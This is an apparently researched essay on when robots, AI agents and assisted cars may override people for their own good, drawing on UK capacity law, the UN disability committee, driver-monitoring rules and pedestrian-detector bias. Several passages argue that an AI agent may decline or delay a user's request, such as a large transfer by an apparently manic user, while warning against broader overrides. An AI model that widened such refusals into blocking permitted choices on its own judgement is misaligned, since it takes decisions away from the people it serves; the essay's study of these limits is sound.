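*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them should decide what is good for a person. When an agent overrules somebody for their own good, the company that built the agent has often already settled that question, and it may profit from the answer it chose.

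### What the law asks first

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people aged 16 and over who may be unable to decide for themselves. Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that the person lacks it. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so.

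A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any of the following: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information briefly can be enough. The impairment may be temporary. Nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance, medical condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The official notes, *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Commentary on Sections*, explain that the test applies to a particular matter at a particular time. Someone may therefore have capacity to choose lunch but not to sell a house, and may have capacity to sell the house a week later.

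Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose equally well. They must also consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, take into account the person's past and present wishes, and consult carers and others where practicable.

Anyone who restrains a person must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint includes restricting someone's movement even if they don't resist, so a locked door can count.

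The Mental Capacity Act is about what a human carer reasonably believes, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to software. Official guidance may not help much, because the main Code of Practice dates from 2007 and is out of date in significant ways, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. The safest design has the agent collect facts and carry out small, reversible measures while a person judges capacity.

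The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) goes much further in limiting such judgements. The committee interprets the UN disability convention, and it objects to three common grounds for taking decisions away from people. A machine could easily use any of them:

- A diagnosis, such as a record that says "dementia".
- A bad outcome, such as a purchase that the machine considers foolish.
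- A test of decision-making skills, such as questions about the purchase.

The British Act does not accept a diagnosis or an unwise choice as sufficient proof, but it relies on a form of the third. The committee rejects that too, arguing that people apply such tests in ways that discriminate against people with disabilities, and that the tests presume we can accurately assess how somebody's mind works. The second objection applies at least as strongly to a chatbot making the assessment.

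The committee instead wants people to have support in making their own decisions. Someone they trust might explain the options or help them communicate, but they still make the decision themselves. If nobody can establish what a person wants despite significant efforts, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, rather than their best interests. It also defends people's right to take risks and make mistakes.

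The committee's position strongly protects impaired people from being treated as things to be managed. It is harder to apply when what a person wants now conflicts with what they have wanted for years. A manic user, for example, may have clear wishes tonight that horrify him in a month. The committee's best answer to this conflict is advance planning, in which people state their wishes beforehand and decide for themselves when those instructions take effect.

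Governments have been slow to go this far. In 2025, the committee was still calling for an end to guardianship and all substituted decisions, according to recommendations collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

### A drunk passenger on the motorway

At 1 a.m., a drunk man in a robotaxi says he wants to get out immediately. The taxi is on a motorway, three kilometres from the next exit. At 30 m/s, it will reach it in 100 seconds.

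In the off-switch game, a drunk passenger who asks a self-driving taxi to let him out on a motorway resembles a toddler. The taxi can be nearly certain that the motorway is a bad place for him to walk, and drink makes him more likely to choose badly. But even a drunk passenger can notice smoke in the cabin or a threat from another passenger, and either would change the plan. The taxi should therefore ask what is wrong before it treats his request as a mistake.

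Being drunk doesn't by itself mean he lacks capacity, though West Northamptonshire Council's *UK Legislation* lists alcohol misuse as a possible cause. He needs to understand only that he is on a motorway, that cars are passing at high speed, and that he can get out in less than two minutes. If he can't take this in, a short delay is easy to justify. If he understands it and still wants to walk, he may be making an unwise decision that he has the capacity to make.

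The taxi can refuse without settling this, because a man walking beside a motorway also endangers the drivers who have to avoid him. The company can refuse to let any passenger, drunk or sober, out there except in an emergency, so nobody has to guess how much he has drunk.

The rule justifies keeping him in the car for 100 seconds, but not driving him 20 miles home against his will. The less restrictive option is to take the next exit, stop somewhere lit with a pavement, and open the door. Until then, the taxi can practise supported decision-making on a small scale by telling him exactly where he will be able to get out, opening a window, and offering to call a friend.

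At the exit, the passenger should normally be free to get out, even if he would be wiser to stay in the car. If he can't say where he is or stand up, a remote operator should take over the conversation and get help. In that case, unlocking the doors and driving off would be abandoning him, even though he asked to get out.

### A resident who refuses her tablets

A robot brings a resident with dementia her morning tablets, and she pushes them away. If she refuses everything, asking her has a value of 0 in the off-switch game, so giving her the tablets anyway looks like the best choice. But the robot can't do that without force or deception, and the game doesn't count either one against that choice.

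The robot should start by presuming that she can decide. It can explain in a sentence what the tablet is for and ask why she doesn't want it. If she understands and weighs the explanation, it doesn't matter that she will have forgotten the conversation by lunchtime. *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Commentary on Sections* mentions a comfortable environment and expert help with expressing one's views as ways to support a decision, so it may be worth trying again after breakfast with a nurse she likes.

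She may also have a good reason for refusing the tablets. If they make her dizzy, her doctor needs to know, and a robot that records only "refused" leaves out the most useful part of what she said.

How long the robot can wait depends on the medicine. Missing one dose of a cholesterol drug rarely does much harm, but missing a dose of a drug that prevents seizures may cause harm the same day. For each medicine, staff should decide how long the robot waits before telling a nurse. They should also limit how often it asks, because repeating the request every five minutes until the person gives in doesn't help them decide. The committee warns against undue influence by those who give support.

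If she lacks capacity for this decision, a nurse or doctor has to work out what is in her best interests, considering what she used to want as well as what she says now. They also need to check whether she validly refused the treatment in advance. The robot shouldn't settle the matter by hiding tablets in her porridge, because she would then lose the chance to object.

A person's objections can carry legal weight even if they lack capacity. On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges ruled on what counts as a deprivation of liberty in care (*A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, 2026). According to a summary by the barristers Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026), a person who can't legally decide where to live may still validly accept being confined there if they are aware of their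 surroundings, have a basic understanding of their situation and show that they accept it. If they object and the circumstances amount to detention, the conclusion should usually be that they are being deprived of their liberty.

Three charities argued that people who lack capacity to consent to their care arrangements can't validly consent to confinement in them. Their concern is understandable because silence can look like acceptance. The court allowed for tacit consent where the person has a realistic opportunity to object, but noted that sedatives can suppress objections.

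The ruling concerns confinement and doesn't settle who decides about medicine. This matters for care robots because they may both confine residents and give them medicine. A robot that turns residents back from the front door should record any protest as carefully as their location. If it also brings a resident sedatives, staff shouldn't treat the resident's calm afterward as consent.

### A user who wants to spend his savings

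A man tells an AI agent with access to his bank account to invest all his savings, £40,000, in a friend's business tonight. He has barely slept for three days, has sent the agent hundreds of messages and says he can't lose. This could be mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy in which people often spend recklessly. He could also be an excited founder with a deadline.

AI companies have published some figures and policies on users in such states, mostly about conversations rather than payments. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. It acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger or even reinforce the belief, and said it was working on an update to make ChatGPT explain the risk and recommend rest. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or hundreds of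 thousands of people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

Such a low base rate makes it hard to pick out the right users. Suppose software flags 80% of the people in such a state and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 56 of the 70 who are in that state and about 1,000 who aren't, so about 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong. An agent that froze accounts on this basis would mostly freeze those of healthy people.

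Companies also have to choose between protecting users and respecting their choices. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only the user. That default is sensible for someone planning a risky climb, but it gives less guidance when it is unclear whether the choice is really the person's own.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, classifies replies that leave decisions with the user, such as asking what matters most to him, suggesting that he consult a professional, or saying that the choice is his. These are good replies in a conversation, but telling him "this is ultimately your decision" does not protect him if the agent then transfers the money.

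Asking a manic user to confirm an investment doesn't help much, because he will probably say yes every time. Waiting until he recovers may help a great deal. Suppose the investment has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to him and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and that he chooses wrongly half the time tonight but only 10% of the time once he has recovered. Asking him tonight is worth −1 on average, and asking him later is worth 4.6. Not investing is worth 0, so waiting is best unless the delay loses him more than 4.6 points.

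The Act also gives weight to the prospect that someone will regain capacity, and a delay is less restrictive than a refusal. But a manic episode usually lasts at least a week, so a 24-hour cooling-off period may end while the person is still ill. A bank or developer could apply a short delay to every user's unusually large, irreversible transfers without diagnosing anyone. A longer delay needs a stronger justification, ideally the person's own request.

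While he was well, he could have told the agent that if he slept badly for two nights, it should contact his sister and hold any transfer above £1,000 for two weeks. This would fit the committee's view of advance planning, because he would have chosen the trigger himself and nobody would have to judge his capacity. The plan should also cover how to cancel the rule. If he could cancel it at once, he would probably do so during an episode, so he might want cancellation to take two weeks as well.

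He could also give his sister a lasting power of attorney over his money. Under the Act, an attorney must be an individual or, for financial matters, a trust corporation, so the agent can't take that role. He can revoke the power whenever he has the capacity to do so.

If he made no such plan, the agent can decline to send the money tonight, say why, and offer to prepare the transfer for later. He can still use his bank's own app. Blocking that app or reversing a payment he made himself would be a much bigger step, and the agent shouldn't do either on its own judgement. It also shouldn't stop his ordinary spending. Under the Act, even someone who lacks capacity must pay a reasonable price for necessary goods, and he could lose his home if an agent held back his rent because he sounded elated.

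## Taking control to protect someone

An agent that takes control changes what the person's own action does. When the man in the library pushes the joystick forward, the wheelchair doesn't go forward. This differs from declining to send a transfer, which the user can still send himself. Soft paternalism and danger to others can justify taking control, but how much control he loses depends on the mechanism.

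| Form of control | What the wheelchair does near the stairs | What the man can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Resist an input | Stiffens the joystick | Push harder and go |
| Blend inputs | Mixes his steering with its own | Influence the path |
| Refuse one action | Won't drive towards the edge | Go anywhere else |
| Stop | Brakes and stays where it is | Wait, or ask for release |
| Prevent use | Won't switch on | Find another way to travel |

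The order isn't quite fixed, because the same mechanism can restrict some people more than others. A joystick stiff enough to make a strong man reconsider may be impossible for a weaker man to push, which has the same effect as refusing his command.

Blending is also called shared control, and its simplest version is a weighted average:

command to the wheels = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the machine's command

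At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. A well-known problem with the formula is that it can blend two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose there is a pillar straight ahead, and the man steers 30 degrees left to pass it while the wheelchair's software plans to go 30 degrees right. With α at 0.5, the average sends him straight into the pillar. The software therefore has to check the blended command for collisions, or pass on the side he has chosen and correct only the details.

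### Wheelchairs that brake for their users

Near the stairs, a speed limit that tightens with distance is gentler than a sudden stop. If the wheelchair can brake at b and has d metres left before its safety margin, the fastest it may go is

v = √(2 × b × d)

ignoring its response time. With gentle braking of 1 m/s², the limit is 2 m/s at two metres, 1 m/s at half a metre and 0.5 m/s at about 12 centimetres. A man heading for the lift beside the stairs would slow down as he passed the edge but would rarely have to stop, which removes most of the embarrassment of a false alarm. He would still stop before the first step if he hadn't seen it.

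Without a wheelchair that intervenes, people with dementia would usually have no powered wheelchair at all, because care homes often consider them unsafe drivers. A chair that blocks some movements can therefore give its user more freedom than she had before. Trials of whether it does so in practice have been very small.

How, Wang and Mihailidis tested an add-on system in 2013 that stopped a powered wheelchair before a collision and played spoken prompts for getting around the obstacle. Two older adults with cognitive impairment completed the trials, driving an obstacle course with and without the system. With it, they had fewer collisions and found that driving took less effort, but they didn't finish the course any faster. In 2011, Viswanathan and colleagues tried a similar chair, called NOAH, with six care-home residents, all of whom had fewer collisions. These trials, with eight people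 on indoor courses, show that the idea can work, but they were too small to show how often a chair would fail to detect a glass door or the top of a staircase.

Reducing a user's effort also doesn't necessarily give them a sense of control. Wang, Korotchenko and colleagues (2013) interviewed 29 users of powered wheelchairs and scooters, five carers and ten professionals who prescribe them. Most supported collision avoidance, and some wanted it for reversing or for learning to drive. But they doubted that it would suit people with significant cognitive impairment, the group researchers mostly had in mind. That doubt is reasonable, because a user who doesn't understand why the chair stopped may push harder on the joystick and conclude that the chair is broken, instead of backing up and trying another way.

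### A driver who stops responding

In a car, the person may be unable to respond at all. Rules for this exist in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which is in force in the EU. It covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed together while the driver remains responsible, and it requires the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. Above 10 km/h, the car has to respond by these times at the latest:

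| What the car does | After the eyes leave the road | After the hands leave the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for eyes or hands | 5 s | 5 s |
| Repeats the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s |
| Tells the driver to take over at once | 13 s | – |
| Starts bringing itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s |

If the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road, it may delay the first request for hands on the wheel by another five seconds, so the last step could come after 30 seconds. It may also skip stages or start at a later one. At 30 m/s, the car travels 540 metres in 18 seconds, and the assistance keeps steering throughout.

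These times are a compromise between reaching a sick driver quickly and not disturbing a healthy one. The first request arguably comes too late. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from a European road-safety body, cites a 2006 study in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering themselves, so the comparison is imperfect. The wait before the last step is easier to defend, because a car that stopped on a motorway after eight seconds would sometimes stop for a healthy driver who was looking for sunglasses.

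The driver can take back the steering at any time, and overriding the assistance must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms. The low limit lets a frail driver override the car, but an unconscious driver slumped against the wheel might also do so by accident. The manufacturer therefore has to make sure that the assistance doesn't just switch off when nobody is holding the wheel. If a driver causes the car to begin more than one of these stops, the assistance must stay off until the car is next started, which discourages people from relying on it to sleep while driving.

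The sequence has two large gaps. It applies only while the assistance is switched on, so it doesn't help someone who faints while driving unaided. The monitoring also can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road, as UNECE acknowledges, so a drunk driver who holds the wheel and stares ahead passes both checks.

ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026, UN delegates endorsed looser standards that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking by itself. Norway expressed a reservation, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that this may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The amendments also change parts of the rules on detecting and warning inattentive drivers. The times in the table are from the original text.

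### Where to stop

The regulation requires a "safe stop", but the nearest place to stop is often unsafe. A car with a feature that changes lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation must also be able to change lanes during the emergency response on a motorway, and must aim for a slower or emergency lane when it can do so safely. A car without this feature may be able to stop only in its current lane.

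Suppose the car stops in a live lane at night, where a vehicle arrives every six seconds and help takes ten minutes. A hundred drivers then have to notice and avoid it. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that somebody hits it is about 10%. In real traffic, a queue soon forms and shields the car, so the first few drivers face most of the risk. Driving on at 20 m/s to a shoulder one kilometre ahead takes 50 seconds. A vehicle coming up behind at 30 m/s closes on the moving car at only 10 m/s, so a collision would involve about a ninth of the energy it would if the car were stopped.

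Continuing is worse if the car's sensors are failing, or if the shoulder is so far away that the assistance would have to handle junctions it wasn't built for. Medical urgency is a weaker reason to stop at once than it seems, because a passer-by can't safely pull someone out of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, and an ambulance will reach the shoulder sooner. A delay of 50 seconds still matters in a cardiac arrest, where the chance of survival falls by about a tenth for every minute without resuscitation.

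### The American law on drunk drivers

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, distinguishes impairment that builds up during a journey, such as sleepiness, from impairment present at the start, such as drunkenness. If the driver is impaired at the start, the strongest form of control, preventing the car from moving, can be used while the car is still parked. This is safer than stopping the car on a fast road, where it could be hit from behind at 70 mph.

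The US Congress chose this approach in 2021, when it directed NHTSA to require technology in all new passenger cars that monitors the driver's performance and identifies impairment, detects a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or does both. The car must then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The technology must be passive, meaning that the driver does nothing special to make it work. Some states already make convicted drunk drivers blow into a tube before their car will start, as three American civil-liberties groups note in comments on the law (ACLU, EFF and EPIC, 2024). The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) reports that these devices have prevented 5.7 million drunk-driving attempts since 2006. But those drivers use the devices under court order after a conviction, whereas the new law would test everyone who drives a new car.

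The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains why it had not yet been issued. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Most driver-monitoring cameras look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. The regulator also needs a test that every manufacturer can repeat exactly, and has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. Stopping a moving car also raises the earlier problem of leaving it in a live lane.

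MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) says the technology already exists. A public-private programme gave carmakers a design for a breath sensor in 2025, and one supplier has announced alcohol detection for two Japanese models in 2028. MADD expects the breath sensor to cost $150 to $200 per car at first. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because carmakers can start integrating a design before it works in a hot car with three drunk passengers and a sober driver. IIHS (2024) argued that a requirement would push manufacturers to finish the work. That has happened with other safety equipment, but a sensor that strands a sober driver damages public support more than one that fails to detect a drunk driver.

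*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column hostile to the mandate, reports that by 24 October 2026 NHTSA had neither issued a rule nor formally proposed one. In January, the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off funds for the rule. In June, its Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to cut them off and advanced the spending bill containing that ban, according to *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Breitbart News). MADD (2026) objects that the committee replaced a duty to regulate with permission to study. In July, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported on a bill to repeal the mandate altogether. Neither the committee vote nor the unpassed bill changes the law, so NHTSA is still required to issue a rule, but it looks unlikely to do so soon. In November, it proposed delaying even its rule on automatic emergency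 braking, a much more mature technology, from 2029 to 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

### A million wrong refusals a day

Americans make nearly a billion trips a day, according to NHTSA's then acting head in an interview quoted by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. If the technology wrongly blocked one start in every 1,000, it would block nearly a million trips a day by mistake.

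NHTSA's report uses a lower estimate of 227 billion trips a year, or about 620 million a day. At that volume, one error in 1,000 means 227 million wrong refusals a year. (The report gives "millions to tens of millions" of errors at 99.9% accuracy, which seems to be a slip, since that range fits an accuracy of 99.99% or better.) The report also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk trips in 2020. Even a system that caught all of them would refuse nearly twice as many sober drivers as drunk ones. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9% accuracy.

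Although 227 million wrong refusals a year is an alarming total, someone who starts a car three times a day would meet only about one. Both MADD and Consumer Reports (2024) cite the IIHS estimate that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year. At 10,000 lives, there would be 22,700 wrong refusals for each life saved. If each refusal delays the driver by 15 minutes, the waiting adds up to about eight months per life. Most people would think that worthwhile, although the estimate depends on every car on the road having the technology and on it missing almost no impaired drivers.

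Delay is therefore a weak objection. A stronger one is that wrong refusals could kill people. If one in 22,700 led to a death, the deaths would equal the 10,000 lives saved each year. The real rate is surely far lower, because most trips are to work or the shops. At one in a million, about 230 people would die each year, which is far fewer than 10,000, but they would have done nothing wrong.

### The families and the critics

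The law is named after the Abbas family of Michigan. In 2019, a drunk driver going the wrong way on a Kentucky motorway killed both parents and their three children. Dingell and Luján (2025), two of the members of Congress behind the law, cited the family when they pressed NHTSA to carry it out. The families argue that people in oncoming cars never consented to the risk a drunk driver accepts. Police can't reliably protect them, because they stop only a small fraction of drunk drivers. Consumer Reports says drunk-driving crashes killed 294 children aged 14 or younger in 2021, a quarter of all child deaths on American roads. MADD compares the technology to seat belts and airbags, which also met resistance, though the comparison is only partly fair because an airbag doesn't stop anyone from driving.

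The law's definition describes a car that detects impairment and limits itself, with no remote control. Some critics misdescribe this. Dick (2026), in *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate*, writes that the mandate lets the government disable cars remotely. Privacy is a more serious concern. MADD stresses that the law doesn't authorise anyone to collect or sell drivers' data, but that doesn't necessarily mean the law forbids carmakers to do so.

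Dick also quotes an example from Thomas Massie, the congressman who proposed the January amendment. A mother driving to the shops before a snowstorm swerves to avoid a pothole, a pet and a patch of ice, and is left stranded when the car classifies her as unfit to drive. Earlier evidence on weaving also supports this worry about systems that rely on steering alone, but it matters much less for a breath sensor that tests her before she sets off. Auto Innovators (2024), the carmakers' association, adds that sober drivers make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate even occasional errors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, considers one error in 10,000 too many because some of the people refused may be in danger.

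The hardest case is one where the sensor is right. A woman has drunk three glasses of wine at home when her partner becomes violent, and she runs to the car. The sensor finds that she is over the limit, so the car won't start, and a more accurate sensor would only make that more certain. The law is more flexible. In *DPP v Bell* (1992), an English court accepted a defence from a man who drove off while over the limit because he was afraid of people chasing him, and who drove only as far as he needed to. But a court can only excuse a driver afterwards, and it can't undo any harm the woman suffers because the car wouldn't start.

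The American law lets the car "limit" its operation instead of preventing it, so the car could offer one emergency start, limited to 20 mph and two kilometres, and connect the driver to an emergency dispatcher. The families could reasonably object that drunk people who aren't in danger would use it too, and that two kilometres is far enough to kill a pedestrian. But most drunk drivers want to get home, and they would have little reason to set off in a car that goes slowly and only part of the way, with a dispatcher on the line.

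Warnings are a poor substitute for taking control. NHTSA noted in 2024 that a sleepy, sober driver may take a break when warned, while a drunk driver may ignore the warning or drive more riskily because of it. The two can look alike to a camera. A system that can't tell them apart would have to choose a response that is safe for both, usually keeping the car from starting and suggesting another way home.

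### Robots that block or hold a person

The linen robot can restrain a resident without touching her. If staff park it across a doorway so that she can't leave, it works like a locked door, which can count as restraint under English law. The reason for blocking the doorway matters. If the robot stops there because she is in its path, it should move away as soon as she has room to pass.

Safety standards give little guidance on when a robot may take physical control of someone to protect them. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including machines that carry people or help them move, and deals with hazards such as crushing and loss of balance. ISO/TS 15066, written for industrial robots that work beside people, sets force limits for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons for the chest and 65 for the face. The limits draw on experiments in which healthy adults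 reported when pressure began to hurt. They apply to accidental contact with workers and don't establish whether a robot may hold somebody on purpose.

These force limits can also miss the main danger to an old person, which is falling. If a 60-kilogram woman stands still with her weight centred about ten centimetres from the edge of her feet, her weight of 590 newtons resists a push with a torque of 59 newton-metres. A steady push at a height of 1.2 metres topples her at about 50 newtons (59 ÷ 1.2) unless she takes a step or grabs something. That is little more than a third of the limit for the chest, so a robot could comply with the standard and still knock her over and break her hip.

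Care homes and hospitals have long experience of restraint, most of it discouraging. Belts and bed rails meant to prevent falls have trapped and strangled people. Since 1987, American law has given nursing-home residents the right to be free of restraints used for discipline or convenience. In American hospitals, an order to restrain a violent adult expires after at most four hours unless someone renews it, and a trained clinician must see the patient within an hour. These rules assume that staff will want to end a restraint, because holding someone who is pulling away is tiring and unpleasant. A robot could hold a resident's arm all night, so its time limits need to be much shorter, perhaps a few seconds, with a person present.

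The usual emergency stop doesn't help either, because a robot that freezes while holding someone traps them. Letting go is normally safer, but not if the person is leaning on the robot at the top of a staircase. Designers have to choose the fallback for each task before the robot touches anyone.

There is little evidence on whether people would accept being held by a robot. Chen, King and colleagues (2011) had a robot nurse touch and wipe the forearms of 56 people. They responded positively on the whole, and clearly more so when the robot said it was cleaning their skin than when it said it was offering comfort, although it moved the same way each time. But these volunteers had agreed to be touched and could pull away, and an experiment on people who wanted to get away would be hard to justify. Until there is better evidence, robots should block or hold people only when the alternative is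 immediate and serious injury, such as a fall down the stairs, and no one else can reach them in time.

### What to record afterwards

Someone who reviews an intervention needs to know whether it was necessary, and a log that contains only "emergency stop, 02:14" can't show that. Mental-health units in England already face a similar problem. The Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018 makes them record the reason for using force on a patient, how long it lasted, what injuries followed and what the staff did to avoid it. For a machine, a useful record would contain:

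- what the sensors detected in the half-minute before, and what the software inferred from it, with its stated confidence;
- the software version and the threshold that triggered the intervention;
- each warning, its time, and what the person did or said in reply;
- which lighter forms of control were available, and why the machine didn't use them;
- the form and strength of the intervention, when it began and ended, and who or what ended it;
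- any protest or attempt to override;
- what happened to the person next, including anyone left stranded.

When a driver collapses, a reviewer can learn something from the warnings alone. If the driver's eyes left the road at zero seconds and the car asked for attention at 5 and 8 seconds, alerted the driver at 13 and began to stop at 18, it followed its schedule. If the driver took the wheel again at 20 seconds and the car continued to stop, the reviewer would want to know why.

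The reviewer also needs records of ordinary trips and of harm that the machine failed to prevent. If a wheelchair logs only its interventions, the reviewer can count how many were needless but not how many staircases it missed. Injury reports can miss needless interventions that hurt no one. UNECE defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision with the assistance switched on that either injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar protection. If a car stopped in a live lane for a healthy driver and nothing hit it, the stop would not meet that definition.

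These records can harm the person they describe. A log of refused starts is a list of the nights when someone may have tried to drive drunk, and police or an insurer would want it. MADD rejects any technology that gives the government or police access to such information. But a driver whom the car has wrongly refused needs the log to prove the mistake. The car could keep the log locally, show it to the driver on request, and delete it after a few weeks unless the driver disputes the refusal or someone is hurt. Developers could still use anonymous totals to count errors across all their cars.

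## Avoiding discrimination by age and disability

A machine can use someone's age to check whether its detector works equally well for everybody, to predict how the person will move, to restrict what they may do, or to choose whom to endanger in a crash. One rule can't cover all these uses. A ban on collecting ages would stop a robotaxi from steering towards the older of two pedestrians, but would also stop its developers from checking whether it overlooks children.

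| Use of age | Example | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a detector | Counting how many children and adults the software misses | Hardly anyone, if the labels stay in the test data |
| Predicting movement | Expecting an old man to cross slowly | The man, if the car sets off too soon |
| Restricting someone | Lowering a car's top speed because its driver is 80 | Every 80-year-old who drives well |
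| Choosing whom to endanger | Steering towards the older of two pedestrians | The person the car hits |

Disability raises the same issues, with the added difficulty that a camera often can't detect it.

### Detectors that miss more children

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people labelled the clearly visible pedestrians as children or adults, which gave 591 children and 19,524 adults. Each detector had to draw a box around each pedestrian, and a pedestrian counted as missed if the detector's box and the correct box shared no more than half of the total area they covered.

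On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The difference is 20.14 percentage points, which the paper describes as "20.14% higher". In relative terms, the children's rate was 85% higher. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

The averages hide large differences between detectors:

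| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | Children's rate ÷ adults' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 points | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points | 1.3 |

CSP had the smallest gap in miss rate between children and adults of the eight detectors, but it missed half of the children, almost twice as many as Faster R-CNN. A developer who compared the two only by that gap would choose CSP, even though it is worse for both groups. Developers should therefore give priority to the miss rate for children.

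*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already found this gap in older methods. It examined 33 of them, and the 24 best all missed children more often than adults. The paper gives the average gap across all 33 as "0.04 percentage points", which must mean four points, because the miss rate for children was about 1.3 times the rate for adults. The test included only 589 people, 7% of them children.

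Both results are best treated as findings about older systems. The eight detectors in the larger test date from about 2015 to 2021 and worked from single camera images. A modern robotaxi also has lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its sensors record the same person many times as it approaches. If each image gave the average detector an independent chance to detect a person, after five images it would still have missed 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults. The gap would shrink to under two percentage points, but a child would be more than 20 times as likely as an adult to be missed. In practice the chances aren't independent, since whatever hides a child in one image usually hides the child in the next.

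Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested newer detectors and some of the old ones on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Their data has no age labels, so it can't show whether the gap for children has narrowed, but it does help explain where such a gap might come from. Both age tests put older people in the same category as other adults.

### Why the gap arises and what reduces it

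Body size is the most obvious cause. A child one metre tall who is 20 metres away looks as tall in an image as a 1.7-metre adult 34 metres away. Suppose a detector finds people only when they look at least that tall. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² could then stop for the adult from up to 33 mph, but for the child only from up to 24 mph.

The published tests probably understate this problem, because Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal images, calculates that when a fast car needs to start emergency braking, a child about a metre tall would be 16.5 pixels high with one of its cameras and 23.3 with the other.

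Posture could produce a gap even if size didn't matter. Brandão points out that children run, sit and bend down to pick things up more than adults do. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that posture affects detection among people in general, even when they looked only at people who appeared large. At a typical setting, detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. The difference for side views is worrying because someone crossing the road is usually side-on to the car.

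When something covered a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 for an eye, ear or the nose. A parked car that covers an adult's legs may cover most of a small child.

Training data could also be responsible. Children made up only 3% of the labelled people in the larger age test. They are often in school when researchers record traffic, and some countries restrict photographing them. If children are just as scarce in the training images, a detector learns mostly what adults look like.

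A developer can separate these causes by comparing children with adults of similar posture and apparent height in the image. If the gap disappears, more images of children will help less than a sharper camera or a slower car. If it remains, the training data is the more likely cause.

Retraining a detector can help some people and harm others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues took a general-purpose detector, trained it further on pedestrians and counted only detections in which it was at least 75% confident. Its overall miss rate fell from 62% to 57%, and the gap in miss rates between people with their legs together and apart fell from 12.6 points to 6.8. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind rose from 7.7 points to 11.5, which a developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed.

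Accepting less confident detections also narrows the gaps. With no minimum confidence, the best detector missed 1.2% of people instead of 10.8%, and the gaps for legs, elbows and body direction all fell below one percentage point. But this also causes more false alarms, which Uber was worried about when it delayed its car's braking before the Tempe crash. A car can reduce this problem by easing off the accelerator for a doubtful detection and braking hard only for a confident one.

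### When a crash is unavoidable

A commission appointed by the German transport minister published *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* in 2017. The report's ninth rule prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that nobody may program a car along the lines of "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame".

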